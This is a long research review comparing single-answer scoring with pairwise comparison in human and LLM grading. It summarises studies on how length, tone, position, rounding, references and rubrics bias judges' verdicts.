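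The handwriting result is hard to compare with results from ordinary marking. Chambers and Cunningham report an effect size of 0.70, and Graham and colleagues found 0.76 when graders scored essays separately, but the two figures are standardised differently. Chambers and Cunningham divided the effect by how much it varied from script to script. Dividing it by the spread in quality of the original scripts, which is closer to what Graham and colleagues did, gives about 0.38. Even that figure is hard to compare with 0.76, because Chambers and Cunningham deliberately chose scripts with a wide range of marks.

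The experiment had no marking condition, so we can't tell whether comparison strengthened or weakened these effects. Besides the number of scripts on view, comparative judgement and marking also differ in their rules for blanks. A mark scheme requires an examiner to give a blank and a wrong answer the same zero, but an examiner ranking whole scripts has no such rule. One examiner said that a prejudice about handwriting was less obvious when marking the same question across many scripts than when reading a whole paper. The effect of blanks may therefore come from judging scripts as a whole rather than from comparing them.

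### Whether many judgments cancel a bias

No More Marking, a company that provides comparative judgement to schools, has teachers judge each piece of writing 20 times. It argues that combining judgments from different teachers makes their errors and biases cancel out, but a bias that most teachers share does not cancel out.

Suppose two essays are equally good, and each teacher has a 60% chance of choosing the neater one. If 20 teachers compare them, the neater essay will win a majority about 76% of the time, and the other about 13%.

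The company acknowledges that its method doesn't fully remove handwriting bias. When it compared teachers' decisions with those of an AI system that judged transcripts, many of the largest disagreements came from teachers who had marked down untidy handwriting. One teacher reviewed her choice and agreed that handwriting had influenced her too much. The company now also lets teachers read a transcript, which removes the handwriting cue. It gives examples but reports no measurement of how much either change reduces the bias.

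### Ratings and choices for AI answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the most direct test of the two formats on AI answers. The researchers collected pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. One group of 13 annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and a second group of 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item, then checked whether the second group chose the answer that the first group had rated higher. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

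| Result from ratings | Tie in the comparison | First answer chosen | Second answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Most of the disagreements were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both picked a winner.

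Much of the disagreement may not come from the format. When Bansal and colleagues compared annotators who had all used the paired format, they counted half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotators. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 62.7% compares one person with a group of three, while the table compares two groups, which should agree more. A better baseline would come from a second group of raters who scored the same answers one at a time.

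The paper also includes a version of the test that can separate the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of having to choose between them. Annotators saw both answers but rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with ratings of answers seen separately on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing a second answer can change ratings even when the scale stays the same, but this comparison also lacks a baseline. The paper doesn't specify whether people or a model gave these ratings.

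### What each format favoured

In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues write that people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. In their main example, the opposite happened. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer followed the instructions. Two of the three annotators who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of those two found the shorter one boring. Annotators who rated the answers separately gave the longer one 2 out of 7 because it broke so many rules, and gave the shorter one 4.

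Comparing two answers can lead a judge to overlook a fault they share. If both ignore the instructions, that failure doesn't help the judge choose between them, and the choice may depend on which is livelier. A person rating a single answer has only the instructions to compare it with. This one example doesn't establish a general pattern.

The study found no preference for longer answers, whether people rated answers or compared them. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers were not consistently longer. The test was limited because all the answers were fairly short and the researchers did not alter their length.

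The format of human evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers side by side with those of a reference model, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the choice-trained model by 11.2. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. The gains from separate ratings may be closer to what ordinary chatbot users would notice.

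### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

Ratings and choices disagreed more often when the answers were close in quality. The ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points in pairs where both formats picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points where they picked opposite winners. Irrelevant cues could also have more influence in close pairs, because there is less difference in quality to outweigh them.

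Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, developed a measure of how easy two models' answers are to tell apart. They had each model answer the same prompt several times and measured the similarity of the texts. Their measure is

separability = (average similarity within the more consistent model's answers) − (average similarity between the two models' answers)

Suppose one model's answers have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, the other model's have 0.6, and answers from different models have 0.5. Separability is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It is low when both models write nearly the same thing or when each model's answers vary so much that neither has a recognisable style.

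The researchers then showed people five pairs of summaries for each text, with one summary from each model in every pair. On 100 news articles, people consistently picked the same model only 46% of the time. Most sets of five judgments included at least one vote for each model when separability was below 0.2, but fewer than half did when it was around 0.4.

Judges who switched between models may have been right to do so, because each pair contained new summaries and the better one may have come from a different model each time. The experiment shows that a single pair can be a poor guide to which model is better. It doesn't show whether close pairs make people rely more on length or formatting, because it did not vary any cues and people did not rate summaries separately.

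Ghosh and colleagues also measured separability in machine translation, but without human judges. Models were harder to tell apart when translating German into English than when translating Czech, which has less training text available. If human judgments follow the same pattern as they did for summaries, side-by-side comparisons of translation systems will be least reliable for the languages that models handle best.

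A proposed remedy is to give votes on easily separated answers more weight in a ranking. With the proposed settings, a vote counts normally at a separability of 0.4, about 0.46 times as much at 0.2, and about 1.7 times as much at 0.7. In a small trial, this narrowed the gaps between models. But it could worsen a bias towards length, because separability measures any difference in the text. In some of the tests, it was high largely because one model wrote much longer answers. Votes on those pairs would gain weight even if people had voted for length alone.

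### Public voting and style control

Chatbot Arena's adjustment for length and formatting is called style control. For length alone, the adjusted Bradley–Terry formula would look like this:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j + γd)))

Here r_i and r_j are the models' scores, d is how much longer i's reply is than j's, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The analysis estimates the scores and the style effects together, so a model that wins mainly with long replies gets a lower score than it would without the adjustment.

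Zilinskas and colleagues estimated from the French votes that each standard deviation of length goes with 8.3% higher odds, which makes γ equal to ln(1.083), or about 0.08. This corresponds to about 14 points on a leaderboard scale like RSI Arena's, which can be enough to reorder closely ranked models.

Style control can't show whether voting side by side makes length more important, because every voter sees two replies. A 14-point effect of length could be larger or smaller than the effect would be if users scored one reply at a time. To find out, a voting site would have to ask some users to score single replies and others to score the same replies in pairs.

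## Scores against comparisons in model judges

Researchers can easily have a language model grade the same answers both by scoring and by comparison, which is much harder to do with voters. In some experiments, comparing two answers makes a judge more likely to be misled by a confident tone, but in others it helps the judge find the better answer.

### An assertive tone in equally good answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four models from 2024 as judges, the small Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B and the large Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They began with 400 tasks in which quality was easy to check. Each task had a question, such as how to pay taxes, and three formatting rules, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. Automatic checks confirmed that the answers followed the rules.

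GPT-4 then rewrote the answers to sound more assertive, more wordy and learned, or more flattering, without breaking the formatting rules. The judges had to grade only how well an answer followed those rules, so the original and rewritten versions deserved the same grade.

When the judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7, they gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two versions, they could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. The assertive tone had the most influence on the large judges, while the small ones often favoured the wordy version.

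A second test used pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The researchers took the answer in each pair that a judge had ranked lower, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite it in one of the three styles, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when judges compared the two answers directly, and about 9% of the time when they scored each answer alone.

All three styles had nearly the same flip rate in comparisons: 35.5% for assertive answers, 35.2% for wordy ones and 34.9% for flattering ones. This could be because the judges generally preferred o3-mini's writing to the original answers, some of which came from much weaker models. The researchers told o3-mini not to correct errors, but they did not test a neutral rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of rewriting every answer twice would have reduced this problem.

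### How much rounding could explain

When two answers are equally good, even a tiny preference for an assertive tone can decide a comparison, but rounding the scores may hide that preference. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score as an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that gave 6 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40% would therefore award 6.4. Such averages would almost never be identical for two differently worded answers, yet most of the reported scores were. The researchers must have rounded them at some stage, but the paper does not explain how.

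If the judges rounded to the nearest whole number and their unrounded scores were evenly spread, a rewrite that raised every score by 0.07 to 0.15 points would change 7% to 15% of the rounded scores, about as many as the researchers found. The same small preference could decide every comparison in favour of the rewritten version. The scale's upper limit could hide more of the effect, because a judge that gave the original answer the maximum of 7 could not score the assertive one any higher.

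Rounding would also reduce flips in the MT-Bench test. An answer that scored 5 against the other's 6 would need a rounded score of 7 to win, since a tie would not count as a flip. Coarse scores could therefore explain most of the gap between formats for equally good answers, and an unknown part of the gap on MT-Bench.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, from March 2025, shows how much information whole-number scores can lose. It used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, its most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, identified the better answer in 72% of those ties. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35% of pairs were tied, and the averages were right in 69% of them.

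Rounding cannot explain why Tripathi and colleagues' judges so rarely declared a tie when comparing answers. A judge that detects only a trivial difference should declare a tie. That judges rarely do so is a real weakness of pairwise grading, even if style has no more weight there than in scoring.

### When the assertive answer is worse

Tripathi and colleagues also paired an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. The judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored them separately, especially when the other answer broke more rules. The researchers then made only the worse answer assertive. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B became much less accurate when comparing answers, particularly if the assertive one broke only one or two rules, but their accuracy hardly changed when they scored answers separately.

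This is stronger evidence than the test with equal answers, for two reasons. Rounding now puts single scores at a disadvantage, because a judge that gives both answers the same score has failed to rank the better one higher. A tiny preference for tone is also no longer enough to change the verdict, since tone has to outweigh at least one broken rule. Tone outweighed quality much more often in comparisons than in scores for the same answers, which suggests that comparing answers led judges to give tone more weight relative to quality.

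An assertive tone does not make an answer easier to read, so relative fluency is not an obvious explanation. The judge may pay more attention to a difference in tone when it sees both answers. Evaluability also predicts little benefit from comparison in this test, because a judge can check whether an answer has three paragraphs without seeing another one. The result may not apply to qualities that are harder to judge from a single answer.

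The rewriting was imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, the assertive version of a camera advertisement left out the required word "innovative", which the ordinary-tone version included. But this mistake made the assertive version worse, so it cannot explain why judges would prefer it.

The researchers also tested whether a change of tone could raise a chatbot's ranking. They ranked six older chatbots by scores and by comparisons, then made the answers from the bottom three more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, these chatbots rose considerably in the comparison ranking and less in the score ranking. However, the score ranking was poor even before the change, since it put GPT-4 in the bottom three of a group that included the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

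### Misleading and ordinary pairs

In *The Comparative Trap* (2024, revised 2025), Jeong, Park and colleagues found that whether scores or comparisons work better depends on the answers. They tested four judges on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it, and on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge identified the better answer.

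| Judge | Adversarial pairs, single scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

All the single scores were probability-weighted averages, so rounding does not explain these differences. On the adversarial pairs, the advantage of single scores fell from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points (six of the 319 pairs) for GPT-4o. The four judges were versions released between June 2023 and August 2024.

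GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when comparing adversarial pairs, so it was favouring the attractive but wrong answers. Scoring the answers separately removed this preference, but accuracy rose only to about chance.

On ordinary pairs, comparison was 4 to 12 points more accurate than scoring. Judges may have seen differences in quality that they had missed when scoring. They may instead have given more weight to detail or polish, which could also raise accuracy because style and substance often go together in ordinary answers. The test cannot separate these explanations.

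Jeong and colleagues then examined why comparison failed on adversarial pairs. They asked GPT-3.5 to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, it had correctly described a flaw in the answer it chose.

This suggests that the judge often detected the flaw but gave it too little weight. The evidence is limited because the prompt required the judge to list weaknesses in both answers, and it may not have used them in its decision. A similar count for correct verdicts would help show whether describing the flaw made any difference.

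### Analysing each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer in a separate prompt, then uses both analyses to choose a winner. In one case, the task was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications, while the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 chose the list for its breadth when it compared the answers directly. When it analysed the list alone, it noted that the task was to give a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

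The researchers also tested a control version that asked for the same two analyses but showed the judge both answers from the start.

| Judge | Direct comparison | Both answers visible during analysis | Answers analysed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

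For the weaker judges, most of the improvement came from analysing each answer without seeing the other. GPT-4o gained almost nothing. On the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, the method lowered agreement with human labels from 67.9% to 65.3% for GPT-4 and from 67.2% to 64.1% for GPT-4o mini. It also needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, although developers can reuse an analysis when they compare the same answer with several others.

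### Seeing two answers or having to choose

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also tested a format in which the judge saw both answers but scored each one. This helps separate the effect of seeing a second answer from the effect of having to choose between them.

The table compares the three formats on two parts of RewardBench. "Hard" pairs come from the Chat Hard set, which includes pairs from LLMBar, and "ordinary" pairs come from the Chat set. The judges did not reason step by step, and the figures use probability-weighted averages.

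| Judge and pairs | One answer seen and scored | Both seen, each scored | Both seen, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard | 79.8% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard | 58.8% | 45.0% | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B, hard | 49.1% | 39.3% | 36.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B, hard | 54.4% | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 94.3% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 95.8% | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 82.1% | 91.1% | 81.7% |
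| Prometheus 2 7B, ordinary | 92.2% | 93.0% | 45.0% |

On hard pairs, seeing a second answer lowered every judge's accuracy by 9 to 14 points, even though the judge still gave scores. On ordinary pairs, it raised accuracy or left it unchanged. Having to choose an answer had no consistent effect. It restored GPT-4o's original accuracy on hard pairs but made Mistral slightly worse. Prometheus did badly when it had to choose between ordinary answers without reasoning first, but reached 90.5% accuracy when it reasoned first.

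The drop on hard pairs therefore comes mainly from seeing the answers together. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the prompts for the three formats also differ in wording. It also measures only overall accuracy, so it does not show which features of the second answer misled the judges.

### Real differences that tied scores hide

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026), Landesberg found that a newer judge, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, did clearly better when comparing answers than when scoring them. The study examined best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge prefers. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and most of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with different instructions.

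GPT-5 could score each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time, but called only 3.9% of direct comparisons a tie. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 scored the answers equally although the dataset's reference scores favoured one. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the difference in reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large.

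Evaluability predicts this pattern. Comparison also led to better selection, achieving 61.2% of the possible gain over picking an answer at random, while scoring achieved 21.1%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier in both formats.

Landesberg describes the reference scores as a proxy for true quality. If those scores are biased toward length or formatting in the same way as GPT-5, comparison would look more accurate than it is. The study did not vary such cues while holding quality fixed, so it doesn't show whether comparison made GPT-5 less sensitive to them.

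Comparison also did worse in a smaller test with four answers per prompt. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, comparing every pair achieved 68.6% of the possible gain, while single scores achieved 79.8%. With GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, comparing pairs achieved 12.3% and single scores 26.2%. These small samples suggest that an advantage in choosing between two answers may not carry over to larger sets of answers.

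Averaging repeated scores can break ties without comparing answers directly. In a pilot with 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy in choosing the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so rounding alone does not seem to explain the scoring errors.

### Unstable winners

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (June 2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks 50 times each, and score every answer 50 times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini.

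On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate, although no cue was added. The rate was above 20% for 28% of tasks. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, which may have caused some of the changes. Setting the judge to give its most probable response reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

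In Yagubyan's study, about 86% of pairwise verdicts agreed with the majority. Verdicts should have split much more evenly if the judges had no preference, so this agreement suggests a fairly stable preference that the average scores barely showed. The preference could reflect real quality, as it often did in Landesberg's tied pairs, or a cue that influenced the judge in the same way each time. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise choices exaggerate quality differences that may not exist, but the study had no reference grades to show which explanation is right.

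Single scores were also unstable, with a judge's scores for the same answer having a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. If the true gap between two answers is 0.19 to 0.36 points, one unrounded score for each would put them in the wrong order about 34% to 41% of the time. Whole-number scores would turn many of these errors into ties, which would make the instability less visible without removing it.

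### Position effects in both formats

Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the score can still depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (February 2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues gave judges one answer and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. They varied the order of the descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

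When grading SummEval summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first description 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma 3 27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The two Qwen3.5 judges also showed some bias on these summaries.

The researchers then compared rankings based on one fixed order with rankings averaged over ten different orders. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may have come from ties, because averaging over different orders gives finer scores than repeating the same order. Telling judges to ignore the order hardly helped. Averaging over three random orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten.

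Pairwise grading has a different measurement problem, because a strong position bias can make a cue seem to have no effect. Researchers usually run a comparison in both orders and average the results. A judge that always picks the first answer will then pick the answer with the cue exactly 50% of the time, the same average as a judge with no preference.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in newer models in July 2026, although they used 18 dilemmas about values instead of graded answers. Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through a subscription tool, mostly chose the same answer letter in both orders on 61% of dilemmas, but this fell to 22% when it was allowed to reason. The problem was less common in several other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Grading studies that use both orders should therefore report both the average preference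 and how often the verdict follows the position.

### Preferences that run in a circle

If a judge gives every answer one fixed score and prefers the higher score, it cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A circle like this means either that the verdicts are noisy or that the weight of a feature depends on the answers being compared. Suppose A is slightly more accurate than B, B slightly more accurate than C, and C much longer than A. A judge that ignores small differences in length but favors much longer answers could produce this circle.

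In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, circles appeared in 4.0% of cases when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability and in 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whether the models were similar or not. Three random choices would form a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. The researchers found that position bias caused some of the circles but not all.

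A third answer can also affect how judges rank the other two. In an additional test, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three answers at once, then replaced one of the answers. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and where the replaced answer appeared.

### The choice of comparison answer

Comparing every pair of models requires a large number of judgments, so many benchmarks compare each model with one fixed model, called a baseline or anchor. The effect of length then depends on the anchor, because a 300-word answer looks long beside one of 100 words and short beside one of 600.

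AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the anchor. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that answer length could easily change the benchmark's results. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the instructions again and compared the new answers with its standard ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

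Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long. In simplified form, it is

P(model beats anchor) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q + φ × tanh(d/s) + t)))

where q is the difference between the models, d is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, φ is the effect of length, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function makes each extra increase in length matter less. If q and t are 0 and φ is 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 68% chance of winning, and one that is two standard deviations longer has a 72% chance. The correction removes the length term, which returns both to 50%.

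After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). However, Arena voters also reward length, so better agreement with them does not show that the correction removed only bias. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes long answers, its ability is hard to separate from the effect of length. Like Chatbot Arena's style control, the correction cannot show whether comparing answers made length matter more.

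The anchor's ability matters too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) tested 22 anchors on 750 prompts with five judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B. It compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. Very weak anchors also did badly.

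The strongest anchor, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons on those prompts did not help rank the other models. A middling anchor is more useful for ranking because it produces closer contests. Cues may also have more influence in close contests, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test this.

### When comparison amplifies or dampens a cue

The clearest evidence that comparison amplifies cues comes from judges released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5 is the newest judge in the direct tests of single scores against comparisons, but its test did not vary any cues. Won and colleagues used more recent models but did not have them grade answers. The gap shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which suggests that current judges may do better on the same adversarial pairs, but more convincing wrong answers could still mislead them.

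Comparing answers is most likely to increase a cue's influence on the judge when the judge could already check quality in a single answer and the worse answer has the more attractive style. It is most likely to reduce that influence when it reveals a difference in quality that single scores missed and the judge can recognise the better answer. Researchers have also found that some text designed to inflate grades affects single scores more than comparisons.

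The table lists the conditions with the most evidence. The effect on cues is an inference where the study measured only accuracy.

| Condition | Likely effect of comparison | Judges tested |
|---|---|---|
| The worse answer is more assertive, but its faults are easy to check | Amplifies the cue | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B (Tripathi and colleagues) |
| The worse answer looks better, and the judge is weak | Amplifies the cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini (Jeong and colleagues) |
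| The worse answer looks better, and the judge is stronger | Amplifies the cue only slightly | GPT-4o (Jeong and colleagues) |
| The answers are equally good, and the judge rarely declares ties | Lets the cue decide more verdicts, even if its weight is unchanged | Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 (Tripathi and colleagues) |
| The judge analyses each answer alone before comparing | Removes much of the amplification in weaker judges | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini (Jeong and colleagues) |
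| One answer is better, but single scores are tied | May dampen the cue by making quality count for more | GPT-5 (Landesberg) |

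## Making quality easier to judge: tests of evaluability in graders

If judges rely on length or tone because quality is hard to judge, they should rely on them less once quality becomes easier to judge. A reference answer or a good rubric could help a grader, just as the range of distortion figures helped students price a single CD player. Providing either is a more direct test of evaluability than switching from scores to comparisons, because a second answer also makes differences in length or layout easier to see.

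To pass the test, a rubric must reduce the effect of length, not just raise accuracy. Most studies report only accuracy. Suppose a judge without a rubric picks the better of two answers in 80% of pairs when it is the longer one, and in 40% when it is the shorter one. With a rubric, the figures rise to 90% and 50%. The judge is more accurate, but length still makes a difference of 40 percentage points. If the figures were 85% and 65% instead, the difference would have halved.

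### Reference answers

A wrong solution could confuse GPT-4 when it graded mathematics questions, even ones it could solve by itself, so in 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave it a reference answer. GPT-4 then made fewer grading errors, but the researchers did not vary any misleading cue.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of a cue effect, in models that compare two answers to a question about an image. The cue was informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples. For a photo of a park, an answer that includes the park's name is more informative than the answer that the name isn't visible, even if the name is invented.

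The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the answer that people preferred. In the second row, GPT-4o first answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference. In the third, it corrected both candidate answers against the image, merged them into one text and used that as the reference.

| Reference | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | Difference | Overall |
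|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 points | 66.5% |
| Its own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 points | 65.1% |
| Corrected candidates | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 points | 75.8% |

With its own answer as a reference, GPT-4o chose the more informative candidate about five points less often, whether or not that candidate was better. Informativeness influenced its choices less, but it became no better at telling good answers from bad ones. With the corrected candidates as references, it chose the more informative answer more often when that answer was better and 19 points less often when it was worse, as evaluability predicts. The corresponding difference for length fell from 32.9 points to 16.9 with GPT-4o's own answer as the reference and to 20.3 with the corrected candidates.

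Evaluability may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o wrote these references from information it already had. Writing the answer down may have made the judge pay attention to that information. Zou and colleagues found that judges often answered a question correctly and then chose the wrong candidate.

The researchers also made quality harder to judge by removing the image. This increased the influence of informativeness by up to 18.6 points, but GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only one point, so measuring accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect. The measurements have some limits because GPT-4o itself decided which answers were more informative and the researchers treated human preferences as correct.

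Some references make judges less accurate. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. On questions with one correct answer, however, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain was mechanical, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

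For news summaries, the judge scored 0.769 when it could see the original article. Adding a correct, human-written summary lowered this to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge objected to true statements that the reference summary left out. The result comes from one judge and one set of summaries, and the study did not measure length or style effects.

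A reference can also introduce a new cue, resemblance to the reference. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models score answers one at a time and checked whether the better answer in each pair got the higher score. References made all six models more accurate, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the weaker answers to imitate the reference.

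The rewriting lowered every judge's accuracy more when the judge had a reference (by 9.3 to 15.9 points) than when it had none (by 6.2 to 10.8 points). Some of the answers may really have improved, because the rewriting model could see the reference. But that alone would not explain why the judges graded the rewritten answers slightly less accurately with a reference than without one.

### Rubrics with described levels

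A rubric usually lists criteria and describes what an answer must contain to reach each level. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which parts of a rubric matter. Six low-cost judges (two models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers to 12 Taiwanese exam questions under three conditions. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from the answers rather than from differences between judges.

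Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the rubric's criteria and levels did not measurably improve it. Without either, reliability fell to 0.628, and the judges gave higher marks and separated good answers from bad ones less clearly. The effect depended on whether the judges could work out the solution themselves. The spread of scores was unchanged on a mathematics question but shrank to about a third of its original size on questions they could check only against the official answer.

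This resembles the flat ratings that students gave Jane's exam scores when they had no reference information. Lin's result is therefore good evidence that a standard makes models more sensitive to quality, but it doesn't show that a standard makes them less sensitive to cues.

Under the full rubric, Lin found that Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but the average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). Without human grades, it is hard to rule out that Luna's answers were better and Sonnet's scored higher because of their length. Lin did not repeat the comparison without the rubric, so we can't tell whether the rubric reduced any bias toward longer answers.

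Stating requirements and providing evidence may also help judges in different ways. Kumar and colleagues found that telling a judge what counted as a defect mainly reduced false alarms, while showing it the source material helped it find more errors. If people and models need evidence to recognise a false statement, a rubric that only asks for accuracy won't make accuracy easier to judge.

Judges do not always use a rubric's descriptions as intended. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions the same. If a judge relied only on the descriptions, its verdicts should have stayed the same after the scores were converted back, apart from random variation. The reversal affected every judge to some degree.

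Rubrics can also create new cues. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite weaker answers to exploit the rubric, and the rewriting reduced judges' accuracy by 0.3 to 3.8 points more when they had the rubric than when they did not. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that naming some criteria encourages judges to ignore everything else. For example, a rubric that left out concision could make padding harder to penalise.

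There is less evidence on people. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to check facts, and Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately. Neither experiment compared the same cue with and without a detailed rubric, so neither directly tested evaluability.

### Worked examples that anchor the scale

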